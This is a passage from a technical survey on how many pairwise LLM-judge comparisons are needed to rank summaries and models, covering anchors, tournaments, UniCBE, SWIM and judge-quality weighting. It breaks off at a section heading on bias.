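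Fathullah and Gales write that with one-order probabilities from Qwen, the variance rule did worse than minimum uncertainty in many cases. In the first table, however, the variance rule needs fewer comparisons wherever both values are present. Both can be true if the efficiency curves cross, because the table gives only the point where each curve reaches 90%, and a rule that needs fewer comparisons to reach 90% can still need more to reach 95%.

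### The missing random baseline

The tables have no row for random pairs, so they don't show how much the reordering rule saves compared with using no rule. The best available substitute is a 2024 test by Liusie and colleagues, who used random pairs with FlanT5-3B, also on SummEval and with the same version of the Bradley-Terry model. With 48 of the 240 comparisons, the judge kept 96% of its full-set correlation, averaged over the four criteria.

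Liusie and colleagues judged both orders of each pair, so their 48 comparisons are 24 debiased ones. These are the corresponding figures for FlanT5-3B, averaged over the four criteria:

| Selection | Debiased comparisons | Share of full-set correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum uncertainty | 39 | 90% |
| Random pairs | 24 | 96% |
| Reordering | 17 | 90% |

On these numbers, random pairs do better than minimum uncertainty, the baseline for the 50% reduction. Random pairs must also reach 90% with fewer than 24 comparisons, so the reordering rule saves less than 30% of the comparisons they need.

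It may save nothing. Suppose the share of quality lost with K random pairs is proportional to 1/K, minus a constant that makes the loss zero for the full set of 120 pairs. A 4% loss with 24 pairs then implies a loss of about 6% with 17, so 17 random pairs would already keep more than 90% of the quality. But quality probably falls faster than this with so few pairs, because random draws leave many summaries unlinked.

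Differences between the two papers weaken the comparison. FlanT5-3B had a full-set correlation of 0.443 in the earlier paper and 0.423 in the later one, so the set-ups weren't identical. Fathullah and Gales also put a normal prior on every score, which can change rankings when there are few comparisons.

It is also unclear whether 48 comparisons means 24 pairs or 48 pairs, each judged in both orders, because one table in the 2024 paper gives the full set as 240 comparisons and another gives it as 120. The results for share of wins suggest 24 pairs, since the rough calculation that matched the observed 78% assumes three opponents per summary. With 48 pairs, each summary would have six opponents and the calculation would give about 91%.

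In the 2024 paper, by contrast, minimum uncertainty beat both planned and random pairs when comparisons were few. On that basis, it should have needed fewer than 24 debiased comparisons in the later paper, but it needed 39. The reason for the difference is unclear. Minimum uncertainty also lost to random pairs on HANNA, but only in batches.

Random pairs may also be a weaker baseline for the Qwen judges, which Fathullah and Gales found to be more overconfident than FlanT5-3B. Overconfidence may be why Mistral-7B, with 48 random comparisons, kept only 88% of the correlation it reached with the full set.

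Random pairs also did well in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), which simulated 100 items with roughly 500 of the 4,950 possible comparisons. Only full Swiss tournaments, which match items with similar results in each round, consistently did better than random pairs scored with a Bradley-Terry model.

Liusie and colleagues also compared their Bradley-Terry model with PairS, a version of merge sort that uses judge probabilities. They used Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B as judges on the four SummEval criteria, with 48 comparisons for the Bradley-Terry model. It had the higher correlation in seven of the eight cases, all except Llama2-7B on consistency, where it had 0.24 and PairS had 0.31. For Llama2-7B on coherence, it had 0.29 and PairS had 0.17.

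The 50% reduction is therefore a result about minimum uncertainty. Adding a row for random selection to the same tables would show how much of the reduction remains when comparisons are chosen at random. This would need no new judge calls, since the answers for all 240 comparisons already exist.

### Differences between criteria

With minimum uncertainty and one order per pair, FlanT5-3B needs 82.8 comparisons for coherence and 30.3 for fluency, a ratio of 2.7. With the reordering rule, the model's ratio between the criteria that need the most and the fewest comparisons falls to 1.6. For Qwen2.5-7B with debiased comparisons and the reordering rule, each of the four criteria needs 20 to 22 comparisons. Much of the difference between criteria therefore seems to depend on the selection rule.

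One possible explanation for the rest is that the human scores for consistency and fluency are bunched at the top of the scale. If raters give most summaries nearly full marks, many summaries tie and only a few bad ones stand out.

Ties alone don't make a relative target easier. Suppose 12 of 16 summaries tie for the best human score and the other four have different, lower scores. The squared deviations from the average rank add up to 340 for 16 untied ranks and to 197 for the human ranks. Even a judge that makes no mistakes then has a Spearman correlation of at most

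√(197/340) ≈ 0.76

This ceiling applies to both the partial and the full ranking, so it lowers the full-set target as well as the partial ranking's correlation. It could help explain why all four judges have their lowest full-set correlation on fluency, but a lower target doesn't by itself mean that a judge needs fewer comparisons to reach it.

Bunching can reduce the number of comparisons if the judge quickly finds the few bad summaries. In the example, a partial ranking that has the four bad summaries in the right places and the other 12 in random order also has a correlation of 0.76 with the human scores. It therefore keeps 100% of the full ranking's quality, even though its correlation with the full ranking is only about 0.58 on average.

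For this to happen, the judge's comparisons have to show the same gap between the bad summaries and the rest as the human scores do. The results for consistency fit this explanation, because it needs the fewest judgements in every Qwen row. But fluency needs the fewest for FlanT5-3B with minimum uncertainty, never for a Qwen judge, and it needs the most for Qwen2.5-14B with the reordering rule. The human scores are the same for every judge, so their distribution alone can't explain the fluency results.

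The quality of the judge's probabilities might also affect the budget. Fathullah and Gales measured FlanT5-3B's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence in a verdict and how often the verdict is right. When each pair was judged in only one order, the error was 0.04 for consistency, 0.10 for coherence and fluency, and 0.12 for relevance. The low error for consistency fits its small budget, but coherence and fluency have very different budgets despite nearly the same error.

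### Budgets below 15 comparisons

Three of the FlanT5-3B entries are below 15, the fewest comparisons that can link 16 summaries. They are 13.8 for fluency with the variance rule, and 14.3 and 14.2 for consistency with debiased comparisons.

With so few comparisons, the summaries form at least two groups with no comparisons between them. Only the prior puts these groups in one ranking, by centring each on the same average.

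A ranking can meet a 90% target without all the summaries being linked. Suppose 14 comparisons link 16 summaries into two random groups of eight, and the judge's probabilities are accurate enough to put each group in the right order. If the program gives the best summary in each group the same score, does the same for the second best, and so on, the average Spearman correlation with the true ranking is 0.94.

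The high correlation depends on both groups being about equally good. If the best eight summaries were all in one group, the correlation would be only 0.50. Uneven splits mostly average out over 100 articles, but a user who ranks the summaries of a single article with 14 comparisons can't know whether the split was even.

The entry of 13.8 also has a spread of 7.6, so it is much less certain than the other two. Debiasing raises it to 16.7, probably because of noise, but lowers every other entry in the tables.

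### Judge size and the 90% target

Larger Qwen judges agree better with human scores, at least in this test. These are the Spearman correlations with all 240 comparisons:

| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-3B | 0.492 | 0.452 | 0.325 | 0.422 | 0.423 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.485 | 0.486 | 0.408 | 0.465 | 0.461 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.504 | 0.489 | 0.387 | 0.505 | 0.471 |
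| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.574 | 0.521 | 0.474 | 0.511 | 0.520 |

The number of comparisons needed to reach 90% shows no such improvement. With the reordering rule and one order per pair, the 3B, 7B and 14B judges need 27.6, 29.5 and 28.6 comparisons respectively, averaged over consistency, fluency and relevance. From the smallest judge to the largest, the number rises from 24.6 to 34.2 for fluency but falls from 34.8 to 26.1 for relevance. With minimum uncertainty, the average over the three criteria rises from 52.3 to 60.7, so the larger judges look slightly worse.

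FlanT5-3B needs the fewest comparisons, an average of 19.6 for the same three criteria with the reordering rule. It also has the lowest full-set correlation, so picking the judge with the smallest 90% budget would mean picking the worst one.

This happens because each judge's target is 90% of its own full-set correlation. Averaged over the four criteria, that target is 0.381 for FlanT5-3B and 0.468 for Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-14B reaches its target with about 28 comparisons, almost matching the 0.471 that Qwen2.5-7B gets from all 240. Using the larger Qwen judge therefore gains about as much as making eight times as many comparisons with the smaller one.

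The match is this close only on average across the criteria. With about 28 comparisons, Qwen2.5-14B does better than the full comparison by Qwen2.5-7B on coherence (0.517 against 0.504) and fluency (0.427 against 0.387). It does worse on consistency (0.469 against 0.489) and relevance (0.460 against 0.505).

A call to a 14B model takes roughly twice the compute of a call to a 7B model, so 28 comparisons with the larger judge take about as much compute as 56 with the smaller one. Those 56 would give a correlation of about 0.47 at best, unless the correlation rises above its full-set value before all the comparisons are made. The larger judge should therefore do about as well or better for the same compute.

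Judges differ in how many comparisons they need to reach the same average correlation, such as 0.424. Qwen2.5-7B needs about 31, since 0.424 is 90% of the correlation it reaches using all 240 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-14B, 0.424 is only 82% of the full-set correlation, so fewer than 28 comparisons should be enough. FlanT5-3B falls just short of 0.424 even with all 240.

Relative targets are still useful for comparing selection rules with the same judge, because every rule is measured against the same full-set correlation. They can be badly misleading for comparisons between judges. Qian and colleagues found a full-set correlation of only 0.157 for Llama-3.2-3B, using the same version of the Bradley-Terry model. A method that reached 0.141 with this judge would meet the 90% target even though its ranking would be nearly useless.

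The effect of judge size is uncertain. Qian and colleagues found a lower average correlation for Qwen2.5-7B (0.424) than for Qwen2.5-3B (0.444). Fathullah and Gales found 0.471 for the same 7B model on the same summaries. The gap of 0.047 between the two papers is almost as large as the gain from 7B to 14B. Differences in the prompts might explain it, but debiasing can't, since it doesn't change the ranking in a full comparison.

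The model family can matter as much as size. Gemma-2-9B averaged 0.504 in the tests by Qian and colleagues, close to the result for Qwen2.5-14B in the other paper. In 2024, Liusie and colleagues found a higher correlation for FlanT5-3B (0.443) than for FlanT5-11B (0.405).

All four judges in the budget tables are old and small by the standards of December 2026, and there seem to be no published 90% budgets on SummEval for stronger judges. The closest evidence from 2026 is the medical exam test by Xiong and colleagues. Gemma 4 31B reached about 91% of its final correlation with five comparisons per question, but the test did not include a full comparison as a reference.

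## Ranking models over a set of prompts

When the candidates are models, a budget can go to more pairs or to more prompts. The full comparison by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, with 22 models and 750 prompts, took 173,250 comparisons per judge. One eleventh of that budget, 15,750 comparisons, allows three quite different designs:

| Design | Pairs per prompt | Prompts | Comparisons for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
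| One anchor | 21, always the same | 750 | 750 for 21 pairs, none for the other 210 |
| All pairs, few prompts | 231 | 68 | 68 |
| Mixed pairs | 21, changing with the prompt | 750 | about 68 |

Suppose each comparison measures the gap between two models' scores with an independent error of variance v. With an anchor, we estimate the gap between models A and B by subtracting two averages over 750 prompts, so the estimate has variance 2v/750. If the judge instead compares every pair of M models on n prompts, the best estimate has variance 2v/(Mn), which is 2v/1,496 for 22 models and 68 prompts. Judging all pairs therefore halves the variance for the same number of comparisons.

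But the errors aren't independent. If model A happens to give an unusually good answer to one prompt, all 21 of its comparisons on that prompt use that answer, and it wins most of them. Adding prompts averages out this error, but adding opponents doesn't. Mixed pairs have both advantages, since every model is compared with many opponents and the comparisons cover all 750 prompts. Using few prompts does, however, reduce the number of answers the models have to write from 16,500 to 1,496.

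Yuan and colleagues measured both kinds of error using GPT-4o to judge 20 models. On a scale where the average score is 1, scores from a single prompt were off by more than 0.25 on average, and scores from a single opponent by about 0.05. If errors on different prompts are independent, using about 25 prompts would reduce the 0.25 error to 0.05. Adding prompts does not remove the error from using a single opponent.

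Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied the number of prompts from 50 to 750, with the open model DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and a human ranking as the reference. The full comparison's average correlation with the human ranking hardly changed over this range, although it varied more between samples when there were few prompts. The average anchor's correlation rose with more prompts and nearly matched the full comparison's at about 600. Using an anchor on 600 prompts takes 12,600 comparisons, and comparing all pairs on 50 prompts takes 11,550, so the two designs gave similar average results for a similar number of comparisons.

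### What one anchor recovers

An anchor takes 2/M of the full comparison: 20% for ten models, 9% for 22 and 2% for a hundred. (Don-Yehiya and colleagues give 16,500 comparisons per anchor instead of 15,750, because they multiply the prompts by all 22 models, including the anchor.) They tried each of the 22 models as the anchor and compared the resulting ranking with the judge's own full ranking. These are some of the results for DeepSeek-V3:

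| Anchor | Kendall correlation with the full ranking | Informative samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 61.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.922 | 56.2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.913 | 61.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.844 | 57.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 45.5% |

The correlation with the full ranking averages 0.90 across all 22 anchors, and 14 of them reach at least 0.90. With Gemma 3 27B as the anchor, 5 of the 231 model pairs end up in a different order than in the full comparison, compared with 21 for o3.

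The strongest and weakest models make the worst anchors, and models near the middle of the ranking make the best ones. Leaderboards nevertheless often use a leading model as the anchor. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest model in the set and the worst anchor for all five judges. Its correlation ranged from 0.66 with GPT-OSS 120B as the judge to 0.82 with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 8B, while the average anchor's was between 0.87 and 0.90. These figures come from the paper's detailed tables, and its summary table gives slightly different extremes.

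The pattern also appeared on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. With 11 models and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation was 0.964 for the two best anchors, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B, and 0.600 for the worst, the much weaker Falcon 40B.

A model in the middle of the ranking makes the best anchor. If the better model always won, an anchor would only separate the models above it from the models below it. The top model would separate no pairs, because every other model would lose to it. A model in the middle of 22 would have ten models on one side and 11 on the other, so it would separate 110 of the 210 pairs formed by the other models. Real verdicts vary from prompt to prompt, so even o3 produces a usable ranking as an anchor.

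"The middle" here means the middle of the models being ranked, so a leaderboard of only strong models needs a strong anchor. A leaderboard that keeps adding better models will eventually need a new anchor.

Finding a good anchor takes few comparisons. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated each anchor's share of informative samples from ten prompts and a random subset of the models. With eight or more models, the estimates correlated above 0.91 with the values from the full data, and the strongest and weakest models always ranked among the three worst anchors. For 22 possible anchors and eight models, this takes at most 1,760 comparisons, about a ninth of the number needed for the anchor evaluation itself.

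Using several anchors also helps. In a separate test, the average correlation was 0.92 with one random anchor and rose towards 1 with more anchors. But each additional anchor requires almost as many judgements as the first, while replacing o3 with an average anchor raises the correlation by 0.10 without any extra judgements.

### Informative samples and the number of prompts

An anchor compares A with B only indirectly. If both models lose to the anchor on a prompt, the verdicts don't show which of the two is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models when their verdicts against the anchor differ, and average this over all prompts and pairs:

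informative share = informative cases / (number of prompts × number of pairs)

The share ranges from 45% for o3 to 61% for o3 Mini. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, no model beat o3. Rankings made with higher-share anchors also tend to correlate better with the full ranking, and the share explains about 59% of the variation in these correlations. Qwen3 235B is an exception, with a fairly high share but a low correlation.

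These shares are somewhat inflated, because the judge could give five verdicts and a slight loss counts as different from a clear one. A leaderboard that records only wins, ties and losses ignores that difference, so fewer of its samples are informative.

The share determines how many prompts a benchmark needs. Suppose A does better than B on 55% of the informative prompts, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The sign test counts how often each model does better and ignores the prompts where they do equally well. If p is the share of informative prompts on which A does better, the number of informative prompts it needs is approximately

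n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

With p = 0.55, the numerator is 0.822 + 0.419 = 1.241. Dividing by 0.05 gives 24.82, and squaring this gives just over 616, so the test needs 617 informative prompts. This requires 617/0.61 = 1,012 prompts in total with the best anchor and 617/0.45 = 1,372 with o3. Both are more than the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard-v2.0.

| A does better on | Informative prompts | Total with o3 Mini | Total with o3 |
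|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

By the same formula, 750 prompts are enough to detect a lead of about 56% to 44% with o3 Mini as the anchor, or 57% to 43% with o3. So the benchmark is large enough to detect most clear differences, but not to separate models that are nearly tied.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test needs fewer prompts than the sign test because it gives more weight to larger differences. In simulations by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, it needed 930 prompts for a 55% lead and an average anchor, while the sign test needed 1,143.

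When only one pair of models matters, comparing them directly takes far fewer judgements. If verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model and are independent, A's share of the informative prompts equals its chance of beating B directly. The judge could then decide between them with 617 direct comparisons. Using an anchor takes two comparisons per prompt, or roughly 2,000 to 2,700 in total. The anchor saves comparisons only because the same ones can be reused for every other pair. With three models, comparing all pairs takes three comparisons per prompt, as many as comparing each model with an outside anchor, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend the full comparison in that case.

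### Circular preferences

Ranking through an anchor assumes that if A beats the anchor and the anchor beats B, then A would beat B. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on AlpacaEval with 20 models. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, two older OpenAI models. The researchers called the judge four times per comparison, twice with the answers in each order, and averaged the probabilities.

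They picked four sets of three models and counted the prompts on which the three verdicts were inconsistent. An average probability between 0.475 and 0.525 counted as a tie. Their main figures therefore include cases such as A beating B while both tie with C, as well as circles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The table also gives the rates without ties, which count only circles.

| Gaps between A and B, and between B and C | GPT-4-Turbo, ties counted | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, ties counted | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
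|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, large | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Large, small | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Small, large | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Small, small | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Circular preferences, where a judge prefers model A to B, B to C, and C to A, are rare in practice. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, they are most common among similar models. A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce them on 25% of prompts.

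GPT-3.5-Turbo also has few circles, although it is a much worse judge. When the researchers averaged its probabilities over the two orders, many were close to 0.5, which explains the high rates when ties count. Xu, Ruis and colleagues suggest that the small preferences that remain come from fixed biases, such as liking longer answers. Few circles don't mean that a judge is good, because a judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a circle.

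Having GPT-4-Turbo write out its reasoning increased the number of inconsistent prompts for the three similar models from 68 to 153 out of 805 with ties counted, and from 23 to 47 without ties. Judging each pair in both orders reduced the inconsistencies by 17% to 44% compared with using a random order.

Over the whole benchmark, these inconsistencies mostly averaged out, and the 20 models' overall win rates contained no circles. But the win rates still weren't perfectly consistent. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, so they should have had the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus. Instead, GPT-4-Turbo beat it 72% of the time and GPT-4o 68%.

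Such small deviations can change the order of models with similar scores. When the researchers used each of the 20 models in turn as the anchor, only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings. Between the rankings from two different anchors, 61% of models kept their rank on average. A single swap between neighbouring models changes two ranks, so these percentages make the differences look larger than they are.

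### What the full comparison adds

Xu, Ruis and colleagues then ranked the models with a round robin, which is another name for the full comparison, and a Bradley-Terry model on the judge's probabilities. The reference was Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. The abstract reports that the Spearman correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, but an appendix gives 85.4% for the same round robin. The difference is length control, a statistical correction for the judge's preference for longer answers:

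| | Spearman, no length control | Spearman, length control | Kendall, no length control | Kendall, length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One anchor | 81.4% | 95.0% | 63.2% | 82.1% |
| Full comparison | 85.4% | 96.4% | 68.4% | 86.3% |

The appendix compares ways of using the judge's probabilities, without length control. Its lower figures, 84.4% and 84.8%, come from turning the probabilities into verdicts before fitting the model.

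Correcting for length adds 11 to 14 points to the Spearman correlation and needs no extra judgements. Judging all 190 pairs of models instead of 19 adds 1.4 to 4 points and takes ten times as many comparisons. With length control, the Kendall correlations imply that the anchor misorders 17 of the 190 pairs and the full comparison misorders 13, so the extra 137,655 comparisons correct a net four pairs.

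The gain also depends heavily on one model. The squared rank differences from the human ranking add up to 66 with the anchor and 48 with the full comparison. Qwen1.5-72B accounts for 12 of the 18-point reduction, because the full comparison moves it from seventh place to ninth, closer to its eleventh place in the human ranking. With a different set of 20 models, the improvement could easily have been zero or twice as large.

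### Swiss-style matching

To get most of the benefit with fewer comparisons, Xu, Ruis and colleagues propose a method called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, or SWIM. It adds models to the ranking one at a time:

1. Compare the new model with a random model that already has a score, on every prompt.
2. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons so far.
3. Compare the new model with the ranked model whose score is closest to its own, leaving out earlier opponents.
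4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the new model has met about log₂(M) opponents, where M is the number of models already ranked.

The new model soon faces opponents of similar strength, so the judge makes comparisons where the order is least certain. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes five opponents, or 4,025 comparisons on AlpacaEval, instead of the 16,100 needed to compare it with all 20.

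Ranking 20 models from scratch takes 65 pairs, based on a count of the algorithm's steps. That is 34% of the 190 pairs in the full comparison and more than three times the 19 pairs needed with an anchor. For 100 models it would take 567 of 4,950 pairs, or 11%, so the method saves a larger share of the comparisons on large leaderboards.

There is little evidence on how much quality this loses. Xu, Ruis and colleagues drew 2,000 random sets of models for each set size. They describe the results of SWIM and the full comparison as nearly identical and show both doing better than the anchor, but they give no figure for the difference between SWIM and the full comparison. They also ran this test without length control, and the anchor's disadvantage is much smaller when length is controlled.

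A similar method that uses fewer judgements did poorly. *Arena-Lite* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2025) placed a new model in a leaderboard by binary search, comparing it first with the middle-ranked model, then with one in the upper or lower half, and so on. With GPT-4o as the judge, the new model ended up 1.72 places from its true rank on average. Comparing it only with the top model gave a smaller average error of 1.39 places, even though top models tend to be bad anchors.

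The binary search divided 500 prompts among about four opponents, so each decision used roughly 125 prompts. The search could not reverse a wrong decision. SWIM uses all the prompts for every opponent and refits the scores each time. It can therefore recover from a misleading result, but it would have needed about 2,500 comparisons here instead of 500.

### A knockout tournament for each prompt

Arena-Lite varies which models it compares from prompt to prompt. For each prompt, it runs a knockout tournament with a new random bracket. It then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results of all the matches to score the models.

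Each tournament among M models takes M − 1 comparisons, the same number as comparing one of them, as an anchor, with all the others. One tournament gives little information about any model except the winner, but over hundreds of prompts nearly every pair of models is compared. Every model appears in at least one comparison per prompt, and strong models appear in more, up to five with 19 models, so the method is most precise near the top of the ranking.

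Son and colleagues tested it with 19 models and up to 500 prompts from an earlier version of Arena-Hard. They collected all the judgements once and replayed them 500 times with different brackets. The table shows the median Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena:

| Judge | Anchor, 50 prompts | Tournaments, 50 prompts | Anchor, 500 prompts | Tournaments, 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.895 | 0.905 | 0.964 | 0.970 |
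| GPT-4o-mini | 0.895 | 0.901 | 0.912 | 0.933 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.896 | 0.897 | 0.924 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.656 | 0.715 | 0.820 | 0.850 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.492 | 0.544 | 0.756 | 0.811 |

The tournaments do better in every row, but only slightly with strong judges. With GPT-4o and 250 prompts, comparing against the anchor scored higher, 0.963 to 0.960. The anchor was GPT-4-0314, an old model probably weaker than most of the 19 models. A better anchor might have closed the gap, but the test didn't include one.

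The number of prompts matters more than the choice between these two methods, and how many are needed depends on the judge. GPT-4o reached 93% of its 500-prompt correlation with 50 prompts, or 900 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B needed between 50 and 100 prompts to reach 90%, and Qwen2.5-7B needed between 100 and 250. A better judge makes fewer random mistakes, so it needs fewer prompts to average them out.

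Very weak judges fail with either method. Even after 500 prompts, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a correlation of 0.089 using the anchor and −0.124 using the tournaments.

### Spreading comparisons evenly

UniCBE, the method of Yuan and colleagues, decides after every judgement which two models to compare next and on which prompt. It gives each combination of models i and j and prompt k a weight, which is the product of three numbers:

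accuracy: 2^−(times i has met j) × 2^−(times i has appeared on k) × 2^−(times j has appeared on k)

convergence: standard error of i's win rate against j

scalability: 2^−(all comparisons of i) × 2^−(all comparisons of j)

The method calculates each formula for every combination of two models and a prompt, and stores the results in three sampling matrices, one per formula. The accuracy matrix gives less weight to pairs of models that have already been compared and to models that have already appeared on the prompt. If two models have been compared three times and one of them has already appeared on the prompt, their accuracy weight is 2⁻³ × 2⁻¹ = 1/16. A pair that has been compared twice, on a prompt where neither model has appeared, gets four times that weight, 2⁻² = 1/4. The convergence matrix gives more weight to pairs whose win rate is uncertain, and the scalability matrix gives more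 weight to models with few comparisons. The program picks the combination with the largest product of the three weights.

UniCBE mostly spreads the comparisons as evenly as it can, whereas the reordering rule for texts concentrates on pairs with close scores. When Yuan and colleagues removed one matrix at a time, removing the accuracy matrix worsened the results most. Choosing comparisons at random in proportion to their weights, rather than taking the one with the largest weight, also made the results worse.

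UniCBE used over 17% fewer judgements than random sampling while keeping a Pearson correlation above 0.995 with the full result. The test used AlpacaEval with 15 models at a time, GPT-4o as the judge and 10,000 random runs. The full comparison would take 84,525 judgements. Comparing every model with a fixed reference model did much worse than random sampling.

UniCBE's advantage over random sampling is small because random sampling already spreads comparisons quite evenly. Yuan and colleagues measured how close each method came to giving all models the same number of comparisons, where 1 is perfectly even. Random sampling scored 0.997 and UniCBE 0.9997. There was more room to improve the balance across pairs and prompts, where the scores were 0.58 and 0.74.

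The saving was over 50% when new models kept arriving. The test started with 11 models and added another after every 2,000 comparisons. When the first newcomer arrived, each original model had been in about 364 comparisons. Because of its scalability matrix, UniCBE then included the newcomer in roughly the next 400 comparisons, until it had caught up. Random sampling would include it in only one comparison in six, so catching up would take about 2,400 comparisons, and another model would arrive before then.

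Much of this saving probably comes from judging new models first. The fixed reference method does this automatically, and Yuan and colleagues found that it also worked well for new models.

In a harder test, they added and removed both models and prompts at random. UniCBE still saved over 10% compared with random sampling.

### Why the savings for models look smaller

The 17% saving is much smaller than the reordering rule's 88% for summaries, mostly because the two savings are measured with different targets and baselines.

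UniCBE's target is a correlation of 0.995 with the judge's full result, while the target for summaries is 90% of the full comparison's correlation with human scores. If random sampling adds noise to the scores with a variance proportional to 1/K, its correlation r with the full result satisfies

K = c × r² / (1 − r²)

where c is a constant that depends on the models and the judge. The fraction is 4.3 for r = 0.9 and 99 for r = 0.995, so the stricter target takes about 23 times as many comparisons. An evaluation that needs 400 random comparisons to reach 0.9 would need about 9,300 to reach 0.995. (The formula overstates this somewhat when K gets close to the full set, where the noise disappears.)

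The baseline matters just as much, because the 88% saving is relative to the full comparison and UniCBE's 17% is relative to random sampling. UniCBE's saving is also large against the full comparison. In the test with changing models and prompts, it reached a Spearman correlation of about 0.97 after 2,000 comparisons, about 5% of the 39,600 needed to fully compare the 12 models and 600 prompts the test started with.

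Conversely, the reordering rule probably saves less than 30% relative to random pairs of summaries. The savings for texts and models are therefore similar when measured against the same baseline. In both cases, most of the reduction comes from judging only some of the comparisons, and choosing pairs carefully adds a modest amount.

### Keeping only some of the pairs

The choice of pairs matters a lot when a design uses very few. An anchor design and a chain design each link 22 models with 21 pairs, so at a fixed budget each pair gets 11 times as many comparisons as it would if the judge compared all 231 pairs.

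With independent errors, comparing every model only with a single anchor doubles the variance of the estimated gap between two other models, relative to spreading the same budget over all pairs. Comparing models in a chain multiplies the variance by 21 for the two models at its ends. These ratios stay the same however large the budget is, so more prompts can't fully compensate for a bad choice of pairs. Adding pairs to a chain creates shortcuts between distant models, and the first few added should help the most.

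### Several judges of different quality

A budget can also be divided among judges. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ_k(s_i − s_j))

The larger γ is, the more clearly a judge distinguishes good models from bad ones. A judge with γ = 0 picks at random. The method estimates the γs and the scores together from the comparisons, without human labels. The comparisons must link all the models, and the paper includes a robustness check for sparse designs that meet this condition.

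In a pool of eight judges, estimates of γ ranged from 0.046 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to 3.511 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo. When one model's score is 1 higher than another's, the DeepSeek judge prefers it 51% of the time and the Kimi judge 97%. For models with nearly equal scores, the information in a comparison is proportional to γ², so one comparison by the Kimi judge gives about as much information as six by Qwen2.5-7B (γ = 1.419). The choice of judge can therefore affect the number of comparisons needed more than the choice of pairs does.

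Six of the eight judges were of lower quality. Treating all judges equally gave a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the reference ranking. Estimating their quality, as the new method does, raised this to 0.92 without any extra comparisons. But the reference ranking was produced by the new method from the complete data, with 45 models and 18 judges, which gives that method an advantage.

The researchers also drew smaller samples of comparisons from 4, 8, 12 or 16 judges, and compared each method's results on these samples with its result on the complete data. The weighted version usually needed fewer comparisons to reach a given correlation, especially when there were few judges.

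A high γ means that a judge's verdicts fit the common ranking, but the verdicts can still be wrong. If most judges prefer long answers, a judge with a strong preference for them could get a high γ and move models that write long answers further up the ranking.

### Sharing comparisons across tasks

Leaderboards increasingly have separate rankings for coding, mathematics, creative writing and other tasks. If each ranking uses only its own comparisons, ten tasks need about ten times as many comparisons as one. Pooling all the comparisons avoids this but produces a single ranking, which hides the differences between tasks.

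Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, propose a compromise. They put the scores in a table with one row per task and one column per model, and assume that a few underlying abilities explain most of it. With r abilities, the score of model m on task t is

s(t,m) = a(t,1) × b(m,1) + … + a(t,r) × b(m,r)

where b(m,1) is how much of the first ability the model has and a(t,1) is how much the task depends on it. Comparisons on one task then also help to estimate scores on related tasks. With ten tasks and 30 models, separate Bradley-Terry models have 290 free numbers to estimate, since each task has 30 scores and only their differences matter. With two abilities there are 74.

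The method first fits the whole table with a penalty that favours a small number of abilities. It then re-estimates each model's abilities and each task's requirements separately, using different parts of the data. The second stage matters for rankings because a fit with a low average error can still have a large error in one model's score and rank that model in the wrong place.

On Chatbot Arena data with ten task categories and 30 leading models, sharing information across tasks identified the best models on each task substantially better than ranking each task separately when comparisons were scarce. Li and colleagues also sort the models on each task into three groups: certainly among the best K, certainly not among them, and undecided. Researchers could then direct further comparisons to the undecided models. The votes in this test came from people, so it doesn't show how much sharing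 information would help with an LLM judge. A judge with the same bias on every task could make the tasks look more alike than they are.

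## How far the full comparison can be trusted as a baseline

Papers that report a saving in judgements use the full comparison as the result to match. Judging every pair removes the error from missing comparisons, but the ranking can still be wrong if the judge gets some pairs wrong.

Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 60% of prompts, while the judge prefers A on only 45%. With 25 prompts, there is about a 31% chance that the judge prefers A on most of them. With 750 prompts, the chance is less than 1%. The extra comparisons reduce random variation but don't correct the judge's bias towards B, so the judge picks the wrong model more often.

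### Bias that more comparisons leave in place

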